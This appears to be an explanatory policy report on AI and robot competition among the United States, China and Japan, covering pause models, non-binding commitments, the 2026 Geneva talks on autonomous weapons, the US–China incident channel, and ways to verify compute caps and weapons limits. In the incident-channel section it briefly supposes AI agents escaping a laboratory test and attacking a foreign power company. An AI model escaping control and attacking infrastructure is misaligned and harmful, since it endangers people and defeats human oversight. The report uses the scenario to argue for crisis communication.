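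A pause also becomes harder to maintain over time if both countries keep adding computers, because a country that breaks the agreement can then advance faster, leaving the other less time to notice and react. In Gan's example, after about 19 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain from cooperating, and the agreement stops being worth keeping. It would last nearly 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but it wouldn't work even at the start if monitoring cost twice as much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause.

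These figures depend on assumed values for costs, risks and national interests, so we can't use them to predict how long a real agreement would last. But the objection doesn't depend on the exact figures. Supporters could answer it by proposing limits on new data centres as well as training runs, which would slow the growth in computing power that makes cheating faster. Both countries would find this harder to accept than a limit on training runs alone.

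### Is "arms race" the right description?

Paul Scharre, of the think tank CNAS, thinks "arms race" is the wrong description of competition in AI. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) describes AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. It also uses a definition of an arms race that requires abnormal growth in military spending, above 10% a year instead of the usual 4% to 5%. In fiscal 2020, the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development, roughly 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at about 1% and called the contest an "adoption competition", in which organisations differ most in how well they use the technology.

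He prefers the term "security dilemma", for a situation in which the steps one country takes to feel safer make another feel less safe. This is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, because fear can drive both countries to arm even if neither wants an advantage. The choice of term may affect what officials do, since those who believe they are in an arms race may skip tests to keep up.

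However, Scharre's spending test can miss a race in something cheap. If the Pentagon doubled its AI spending from 0.7% of its budget to 1.4% in a year, its total budget would grow by only 0.7%. Cheap drones with better software would also add little. Much of the money is also outside military budgets. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) describes a boom in military and dual-use investment and a blurring boundary between civilian and military work. A country that sees commercial models and robots entering its rival's army has reason to react, regardless of how much the rival's defence ministry spends on AI.

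Scharre accepts that rivals could still race to the bottom on safety, and gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Its developers were under pressure to meet a schedule and carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. An army that rushed an armed robot into service could similarly test its software too little.

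His first recommendation is therefore that each country test its own military AI thoroughly. An army benefits from weapons that work as its commanders intend, so it has reason to test them even if its rivals refuse every limit.

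## What have the rivals agreed so far?

An army can test its own weapons without anyone else's consent, but most other limits also require a promise from the rival. The United States, China and Japan have made or joined quite a few commitments on AI and robots since 2022. The table lists the main ones, none of which is legally binding.

| Promise | Date | Which of the three took part | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
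| Not to arm general-purpose robots | October 2022 | American and Chinese companies | Companies' open letter |
| The Hague call on military AI | February 2023 | All three | Governments' declaration |
| Hiroshima code of conduct | October 2023 | United States, Japan | Voluntary code for companies |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | November 2023 | All three | Governments' declaration |
| Frontier AI safety commitments | May 2024 | American and Chinese companies | Companies' pledge |
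| Seoul blueprint on military AI | September 2024 | United States, Japan | Governments' declaration |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | November 2024 | United States, China | Leaders' statement |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | United States, China | Agreement to talk |
| Human role in major military action | November 2026 | United States, China (by the American account) | Spoken understanding |
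| UN work on autonomous weapons | November 2026 | All three | Mandate to draft a text |

### The robot makers' letter

In October 2022 six robotics companies promised in an open letter not to put weapons on general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also promised to check, when possible, what buyers planned to do with the robots. The signatories were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and Open Robotics from the United States, Unitree from China, ANYbotics from Switzerland and Clearpath Robotics from Canada. No Japanese company signed.

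A video that spread in the summer of 2022, before the letter, showed a Unitree robot firing a sub-machine gun in Russia. In 2023 American marines tested a rocket launcher on a robot dog that appeared to be a Unitree Go1. The robot dog that carried a rifle in China's 2024 exercise with Cambodia also looked like a Unitree model.

These sightings don't prove that Unitree broke its promise, because the letter binds only the companies that signed it, not their customers. It also didn't appoint anyone to investigate such cases. Armies can buy from companies that never signed, such as Ghost Robotics or China's Norinco. Boston Dynamics has backed a Massachusetts bill that would make arming robots illegal for buyers as well, but the bill exempts the military.

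The letter is the only promise in the table that specifically concerns commercial robots. The governments' agreements would affect a robot dog only through the AI model that controls it, or if somebody turned it into a weapon. ISO's safety standards also cover commercial robots, but they are voluntary and deal with hazards such as a robot arm hitting a worker.

### Two clubs for AI rules

Japan's main contribution is the Hiroshima AI Process. In October 2023 the G7 governments published a code of conduct that asks developers of advanced AI to look for dangers before and after releasing a model, report its limits publicly and share information about incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, now collects reports on how companies follow the code. It published the first twenty in April 2025, including those from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and SoftBank. More than fifty countries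 have joined a "Friends Group" that Japan started to promote the code, but China isn't one of them.

A country without a frontier model has got competing companies to answer the same questions in public, so outsiders can compare them. This is a real achievement, but a company can take part even if it reports that it does very little.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. That autumn President Xi promoted the idea at the summit of APEC, the forum of Asia-Pacific economies, according to *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says* (Stan, 2026). The plan appeals to poorer countries that had no say in the G7's code. The United States is unlikely to join. In September 2025 President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the country rejected "centralized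 control and global governance of AI".

The three countries sometimes sign the same texts, which tend to be about dangers or cooperation in general. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, they and 25 other countries agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". All three also belong to APEC, whose ministers adopted a statement on AI cooperation in July 2026. In November the Chinese chair of APEC's senior officials announced an "important consensus" on AI but, as Stan reports, gave no details.

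Companies have gone a little further. In May 2024 sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, promised to set limits on risk and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. This is the closest thing so far to a shared limit on frontier AI, but each company sets its own limits and judges for itself whether a model has reached them. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't sign, although they were among 17 companies that made separate safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance that December.

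### Shrinking support for rules on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on the responsible military use of AI. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States, China and Japan, endorsed a general call for responsible use. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed blueprint, which included the principle that people must remain responsible for what military AI does. The United States and Japan endorsed it, but China declined.

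In February 2026 the summit moved to A Coruña in Spain, where only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text. Neither the United States nor China signed. Its provisions were mostly measures a careful army would take anyway, such as clear chains of command, training and thorough testing. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves while their adversaries moved fast.

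The American refusal seems to reflect the Trump administration's general dislike of international rules on AI more than the burden of the promises, since the Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons already requires human judgment and testing. This suggests that the United States could reject even an undemanding text if it came out of a large international meeting.

### Geneva: from "negotiate" to "elaborate"

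Most states would prefer a treaty on autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties include the United States, China, Japan and Russia. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. This process has worked for at least one new type of weapon. In 1995 the parties banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before armies had used them widely.

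In early September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted a report that, according to worldradio.ch's *New global accord close to being finalised*, defines lethal autonomous weapons and affirms the need for meaningful human control. Campaigners complained that it left out weapons designed to strike people directly. The full conference then met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty.

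*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text got weaker. The account appeared with Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but it is unusually precise about the wording. Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". Under the text at about two on Saturday morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

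The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft a text. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), states will decide whether it should be binding only after the experts finish. That decision also requires consensus, so Russia or the United States could block a binding text.

It is less clear how much of this the United States caused. JURIST and Løvold name both Russia and the United States. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says diplomats accused Russia of deliberately stalling while American delegates looked for a compromise. These accounts are compatible, because the United States wanted voluntary rules and, according to a Human Rights Watch adviser, proposed taking five years, but Russia refused the final wording.

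The same summary puts China among the countries that supported or would accept a new protocol, and Japan among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. It lists European states in both groups, so it is only a rough guide. China gives up little by taking this position while Russia is blocking a treaty, and the weapons it has proposed to ban are ones hardly any army would want. Japan's position is more surprising, because it has told the UN that it doesn't intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. It would give up nothing by making that promise binding, but it would be voting against the United States, the ally that protects it.

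Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count, but JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. These countries could write a treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines and cluster bombs. Human Rights Watch adviser Bonnie Docherty, who worked on earlier treaties of this kind, thinks 15 months could be enough. But the United States, China and Russia never joined the landmine and cluster bomb treaties, while Japan joined both. A quick treaty on autonomous weapons would probably divide the United States, China and Japan in the same way, and would not bind the two armies that are buying the most.

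The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, defended the conference's result as a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but admitted that the UN secretary-general had wanted a legally binding deal in 2026. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), negotiators insist that the compromise was better than nothing. It does at least give states a shared draft to work on, which they wouldn't have if the conference had failed.

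### Washington and Beijing start to talk

American and Chinese leaders first reached an agreement on military AI in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. It was an easy promise, since the United States already had this policy and neither country had shown any wish to let a computer start a nuclear war. The leaders didn't specify how much AI could do before that decision, such as detecting an attack or recommending a response.

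Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The published results were mainly about trade and a general aim of "constructive strategic stability". The two leaders also seem to have reached some understanding on AI. In July a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China wanted to carry out their "important consensus" in this field, but he didn't say what it was.

Officials then met in New York on 20 September, led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for the United States (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), counted the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' regular trade talks. Their diplomats had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Having trade negotiators handle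 AI helps because they meet often and both leaders care about the results, but it also makes it easier for either side to delay safety talks because of disputes over soybeans or chips.

Xi's visit to Washington a few days later produced two agreements on AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House both announced that China and the United States would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

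An incident channel could be useful even to governments that refuse every limit. If AI agents escaped from a test at an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese power company, it would look to the Chinese government much like an attack by the American government. A quick, credible explanation, with technical details that helped Chinese engineers stop the agents, might prevent retaliation. But it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what the two sides would tell each other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A laboratory might also hesitate to let its government describe an embarrassing failure to a rival government.

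The two governments' accounts of the September visit differed on a small point. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese account kept the usual word for AI, and China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American term. The difference is a reason to read both governments' accounts before treating something as agreed.

Japan takes no part in any of these talks. The September results included a line recalling that China and the United States were allies in the Second World War, which a commentary in Shenzhen News took as a message to Japan. Japan is poorly placed to mediate because of its own dispute with Beijing, and is more likely to influence AI diplomacy through groups such as the G7.

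### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the US government had announced new limits on China's access to rented AI chips.

Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders were very interested in superintelligence and thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he said he opposed and wouldn't allow strong regulation of the technology.

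Bessent was more specific the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he says the leaders agreed that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he described a narrower promise that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and that no major operation should start without a person involved.

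These are very different promises. If a general ordered an attack on a town and sent in 200 robot dogs that choose their own targets, the attack would respect the narrower promise, because a person was involved in starting the operation. The broader promise would also require a person to be involved in every decision to shoot. The narrower version would hardly restrict either army, because no government has said it wants AI to start major operations on its own. The broader version would rule out weapons that both countries are working towards. Until someone publishes a text, it is safer to assume the narrower one.

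A third American version came from delegates in Geneva, in the last days of the weapons conference. According to Bot Mutiny, they said that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, which is a weaker claim than saying the two had agreed on it. Bot Mutiny also reports that the delegates remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

All three versions are American, and it isn't clear whether China has published anything that confirms them. Xi's remarks, as reported by BigGo Finance, are about relations between the two countries in general. Xi probably did say something of the kind, since China has long supported human control. But both governments published the promise they made in Lima in 2024, and until Beijing does the same for the Shenzhen understanding, it is weaker than the Lima one, even though it seems to cover much more. *Trump and Xi agreed to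 keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work.

It also isn't clear whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that Bessent said the dialogue had been launched, but he may have meant the September meeting. In a speech reported that day in 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), he said that the United States would discuss superintelligence with China during the APEC summit. He hoped to set up a way for the two countries to notify each other of risks and to exchange standards for testing large models. The leaders did discuss superintelligence in Shenzhen, but the Reuters and BigGo accounts don't mention a separate meeting of officials. If officials didn't meet separately, the two countries missed the first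 deadline they had set themselves.

Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects them to deal with tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each country's goods and the future of their tariff truce. Neither leader has publicly promised an AI agreement. The summit would be a natural place to put the Shenzhen understanding in writing, and one sentence affirming it in both countries' statements would confirm that China accepts it.

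### Is talking worth much without limits?

A sceptic can make a strong case that these promises are empty. After four years of them, neither country has agreed to give up a weapon it wanted or a model it planned to train. The nuclear statement of 2024 led to no published rules on how either military may use AI near its nuclear forces. Vague promises can even do harm if governments use them to avoid firmer ones. The American delegates in Geneva came close to doing this when they cited the leaders' talks while resisting a treaty.

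Channels also fail when governments choose not to use them. The American and Chinese defence ministries already had a direct line in February 2023, but China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct line between their capitals in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August and agreed to the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. People who think channels have to come before limits usually cite this sequence, but the direct line probably didn't cause the treaties. The crisis had frightened both governments into wanting all three. If so, the American and Chinese leaders may accept real limits only after an AI incident has frightened them, and a working channel would at least let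 officials act quickly when it happens.

In the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, described the September emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis procedures as an attempt to give the relationship a firmer basis than personal diplomacy between the two leaders. That seems right, and a firmer basis matters all the more because the warmth between Trump and Xi may not outlast their time in office. It also suggests taking the 2026 agreement on an incident channel more seriously than the promise to keep a human involved, which changes little if nobody defines "involved". The channel could start working as soon as each side named an office to answer it and gave the other a list of the incidents it would report. Both steps would be easy and neither would require a country to slow down, so if the governments haven't managed even this by the middle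 of 2027, the sceptics will have the stronger case.

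## Could an agreement be checked, and what would make it hold?

An incident channel carries only what each government chooses to report, but a limit on weapons or AI models would need independent evidence of compliance. The quality of that evidence would depend on what an inspector can see, which varies widely among four possible limits.

| Limit | What an inspector could see | What could stay hidden | Checkable? |
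|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on large AI training runs | Chips, buildings, power use, network traffic | Small sites, better algorithms | Not yet, but probably within a few years |
| Human control of weapons | Hardware, written procedures, wreckage, later records | The software running during an attack | Barely |
| No weapons on commercial robots | Products, makers' sales records, photographs | Changes that buyers make | Makers yes, armies hardly |
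| Common safety and incident rules for robots | Robots on sale, test results, accident records | Accidents nobody reports | Mostly, with existing methods |

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody could yet reliably check compliance with rules on data centres, but that five years of serious work could change this. They expected that only limited checks on AI weapons would be possible even then.

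### Counting the chips

Frontier training needs thousands of AI chips working together for months, so inspectors checking a cap on training runs would start by counting chips.

New chips are the easiest to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors at these companies could record each chip and follow it to a registered data centre. But they wouldn't see the chips that China makes for itself, so Beijing would have to open its own factories to inspectors too.

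Older chips are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings for only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after further work.

Satellites can find large data centres. One with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a supermarket or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

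How much a hidden site matters depends on the cap. Proposed caps range from 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) to 10²⁷. Running at 40% of their top speed, 1,000 H100 chips would reach 10²⁴ in about a month but would need 80 years to reach 10²⁷. A site with 100,000 chips could reach 10²⁷ in ten months but would be difficult to hide.

A high cap is therefore much easier to check, but it allows more powerful models and becomes less useful as better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer calculations. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets a low cap of 10²⁴ calculations and would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, though satellites could not find a group as small as 16 chips. The treaty would also restrict some AI research, which would be harder to check than chips because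 a new algorithm can fit in a notebook. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors might check compliance with such restrictions.

### Checking what a data centre does

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to find out what the chips are doing without learning the company's secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this.

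| Method | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a signed record of what it ran | Some exist, but new ones would take years |
| Network taps | Devices record the data passing between chips | Small pilots |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare readings with the declared work | Laboratory tests |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations under legal protection | Ready to set up |
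| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Ready, but reliability unknown |
| National intelligence | Agencies use satellites, spies and intercepted messages | In use, but outsiders can't easily confirm the findings |

A network tap could work in four steps:

1. The company declares which programs and data it is using.
2. The tap calculates a fingerprint of the traffic, a short code that would change if the data changed but doesn't reveal the data.
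3. Inspectors pick a period at random, and the company sends the full data for it to a neutral data centre that both countries have examined. The fingerprint proves that the data is genuine.
4. The neutral centre reruns the work and reports only whether it matches the declaration.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting such a device on the link between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors don't have to trust the chips inside. The device would provide evidence about declared sites but wouldn't find undeclared ones.

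Power meters are simpler. During training, thousands of chips calculate, exchange results and start again, so their power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter can usually detect within a day that a company is training a model while claiming only to run one for users. With the best disguise, about one run in seven was still undetected after a day, but training an equally good model took 93% more computing.

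Meters are much worse at measuring the amount of computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that, in the worst case, power readings couldn't rule out hidden work larger than a machine's entire declared capacity. When inspectors could also rerun the declared work under the most favourable conditions, the share that could stay hidden fell to about 6%. That would still allow about 7 × 10²⁵ hidden operations a year in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, enough to exceed a cap of 10²⁵ but not one of 10²⁷.

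Whistleblowing needs no new technology. If 200 people know about a secret training run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. As AI takes over more of the laboratories' work, fewer people will need to know, so whistleblowing may be at its most useful now.

On-site inspection is also ready to use, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), although it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video tours in which a remote auditor tells staff where to point the camera. It suggests trying such methods on export controls first, since the United States already wants to know where its chips are. That would give inspectors practice, but Beijing might then associate the methods with being denied chips.

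The rest still has to be built. Harack and colleagues estimated that a crash programme could cover a few key data centres in about a year, and that a wider system would take one to three years of intense effort. A year later, the work was still at the pilot stage. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the engineering company Amodo describes its trial of network taps on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, has a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures.

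### Why weapons and robots are harder to check

Two drones can look identical even if one waits for an operator's approval before firing and the other doesn't. An army could show inspectors that a weapon's AI has no connection to the trigger, or that its computer is too weak to run the weapon without an operator. But inspectors would have to examine the weapon closely, and almost any detail of its design could help an enemy defeat the weapon.

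Even if an army overcame this and proved that a robot contained an approved AI model, it could install a different one the next day. Harack and colleagues call this the software update problem. Hardware that accepted only one model would solve the problem, but would also block updates that fix faults.

Another proposed method is for each weapon to log its commands and sensor readings. The army would at first hand over only digital fingerprints of the logs. After the war, neutral analysts could examine the full logs and use the fingerprints to confirm that nobody had altered them. This needs less new technology than the other methods, but armies may be unwilling to reveal how they fight, even years later. It could at least discourage commanders from falsely claiming that a person approved a strike.

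Commercial robots are more open to inspection, and there are still far fewer of them than AI chips. Zhang cites an estimate of about 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. But a single robot dog with a rifle would break a ban on arming robots, while a laboratory would need thousands of chips in one place to break a cap on training. Robots also move around, change hands and cost less than many cars.

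Inspectors could check that robot makers don't sell weapon mounts or firing software, and that they keep records of their customers. If an armed robot was later photographed or its wreck was found, investigators could use its serial number to trace the first buyer. This would be good evidence against a careless maker but weaker evidence against a government, which could say that the robot was stolen or resold.

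Makers could also build limits into their robots. Civilian satellite navigation receivers have to shut down above certain speeds or altitudes, so that nobody can use them to guide a missile. A robot dog would be harder to limit this way, because it would have to distinguish a rifle from a camera of the same weight. Research laboratories also buy robots to install their own software, which could remove the limit. Built-in limits therefore suit sealed consumer robots better than the sturdy, programmable ones an army would want.

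Safety rules are the easiest to check because inspectors can buy a robot and test it. They can measure how quickly it stops after someone presses the emergency button and how hard its arm pushes against a person, and repeat the tests after each major update. Neither country has to show the other its factories or its code.

Incident reports depend more on honesty. Harack and colleagues point out that international health rules require countries to report dangerous outbreaks, but countries have often failed to do so. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* describes the new American and Chinese channel as covering serious incidents with each country's superintelligence models, which would probably exclude a factory robot that injured a worker. Checking reports against accident records from hospitals, insurers and employers would make a separate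 reporting system for robots harder to evade.

### What parts suppliers could reveal, and how Japan could help

The sales records of the Japanese and German companies that make the best gears and screws could reveal how many advanced robots a country can build, but they would reveal little about what the robots are for. An order of 30,000 precision reducers could go into about 1,000 small humanoids or 5,000 factory arms. The records would also become less informative as Chinese makers switched to Chinese parts.

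Magnets are even less useful for counting robots, although China dominates the supply. If a humanoid needs about 3 kg of rare-earth magnets, 100,000 humanoids need 300 tonnes. The world makes more than 200,000 tonnes a year, mostly for cars, wind turbines and appliances, so nobody would notice the extra 300 tonnes. Beijing could still require buyers to promise not to use its magnets in armed robots, but it would have trouble checking whether they kept that promise.

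Japan could contribute more by helping to count chips. Tokyo Electron makes most of the machines that coat silicon wafers with light-sensitive chemicals, and Ajinomoto, a food company, makes nearly all of the insulating film inside high-end chip packages. Inspectors could use the two companies' sales figures for China to help estimate how many chips Chinese factories make, which they can't learn from TSMC's records. Beijing would have to agree to this use of the figures, or it would see them as intelligence for the next round of export controls.

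Japan also has experience with international inspection. At Rokkasho, a plant designed to separate plutonium from used nuclear fuel, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has its own instruments and shares a laboratory with Japanese staff. Engineers with that experience could help design checks that a company could accept. But Japan is an American ally, so it is an unlikely site for a neutral data centre that China would have to trust.

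### Missiles and germs

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. They destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each country posted inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished a banned missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one, the SS-25, that looked the same from the outside. They measured the neutrons coming from the warheads. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so the readings differed and nobody had to open the missile.

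The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow didn't admit the truth until 1992. Even with inspectors, checking would have been hard, since the same equipment can grow germs for vaccines or weapons. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats.

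Large data centres are more like the missiles because they are few, expensive and physically distinctive. Robot dogs and algorithms are more like the germs. But Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent of the neutron reading. Inspectors can count chips, but no instrument can yet prove that a model won't do something dangerous.

Good checks don't guarantee that a treaty will last. Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

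### What rivals can study together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four dangers of joint safety research: the research could make AI more powerful, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or let the rival plant a hidden flaw. Bucknall and colleagues find that verification methods and shared procedures are the most suitable topics, while joint computing facilities and tests of AI models are riskier.

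Rivals have worked together on similar problems. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and both countries were safer if neither had an accident. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let one another fly over their territory with cameras of an agreed resolution, which limited what the visitors could learn.

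For AI, Bucknall and colleagues suggest a common definition of an incident and standards for protecting models from theft. Robot makers could add tests for emergency stops, falls and failed updates. They could discuss these tests in the main American automation association, which already has 40 to 50 Chinese member companies, according to its president, Jeff Burnstein.

Washington and Beijing also plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models. This is one of the riskier topics, because testers have to draw out a model's full abilities to find out whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon, and their techniques may also make it more capable. Even telling models to "think step by step" once improved their results a lot. The two governments could start with less sensitive questions, such as how to tell whether a model's training data included the test questions.

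### When are partial checks enough?

Sceptics argue that secrecy and rapid progress will defeat all of these schemes. A country could hide a small data centre, use a better algorithm that nobody else knows about, or split a training run between many sites. By the time inspectors adapted, a secret project might already have succeeded. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures support part of this argument, because hidden sites become almost impossible to find as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls.

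Checks on an agreement don't have to catch every violation. When the American negotiator Paul Nitze defended the INF Treaty, he proposed that checks should detect any militarily important violation early enough to respond. A few hidden missiles wouldn't have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of nuclear weapons.

Suppose a country gains 1 if it cheats unnoticed and loses 4 if the other country catches it, because the agreement ends and it faces penalties. Cheating is then a bad bet if the chance of detection is above 20%. If cheating secretly produced a superintelligence worth 100 instead of 1, the chance would have to exceed 96%. Partial checks can therefore support a ban on arming commercial robots much more easily than a cap on frontier AI, because a few armed robots would gain an army little.

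Gan reaches a related result for a pause in AI development. Between equally capable countries, the pause holds only if a cheater would need a long lead to gain a decisive advantage, so that the other country has time to react. Combining several checks could give earlier warning. Three independent checks that each catch half of all violations would together catch 88%. But the checks may not be fully independent, since the same government can pressure the staff, control the building and tamper with the meters.

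For frontier AI, then, the sceptics are right that a strict cap can't be checked with today's tools. Their case against a high cap is weaker, because only a very large project could break it. Even an imperfect meter helps there, because a project that needs 93% more computing to avoid detection is slower and harder to hide.

The countries would also have to agree in advance on what happens after a suspicious reading. They could require an explanation within a day and an inspection within a week, and treat a refusal as a violation, much as nuclear inspectors do. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House still rejects global governance of AI, so an international agency seems unlikely for now. But the INF Treaty didn't need one, because each country sent its own inspectors.

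*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. The United States and China could begin with a register of large data centres and a few trial visits, neither of which would require them to stop training AI models.
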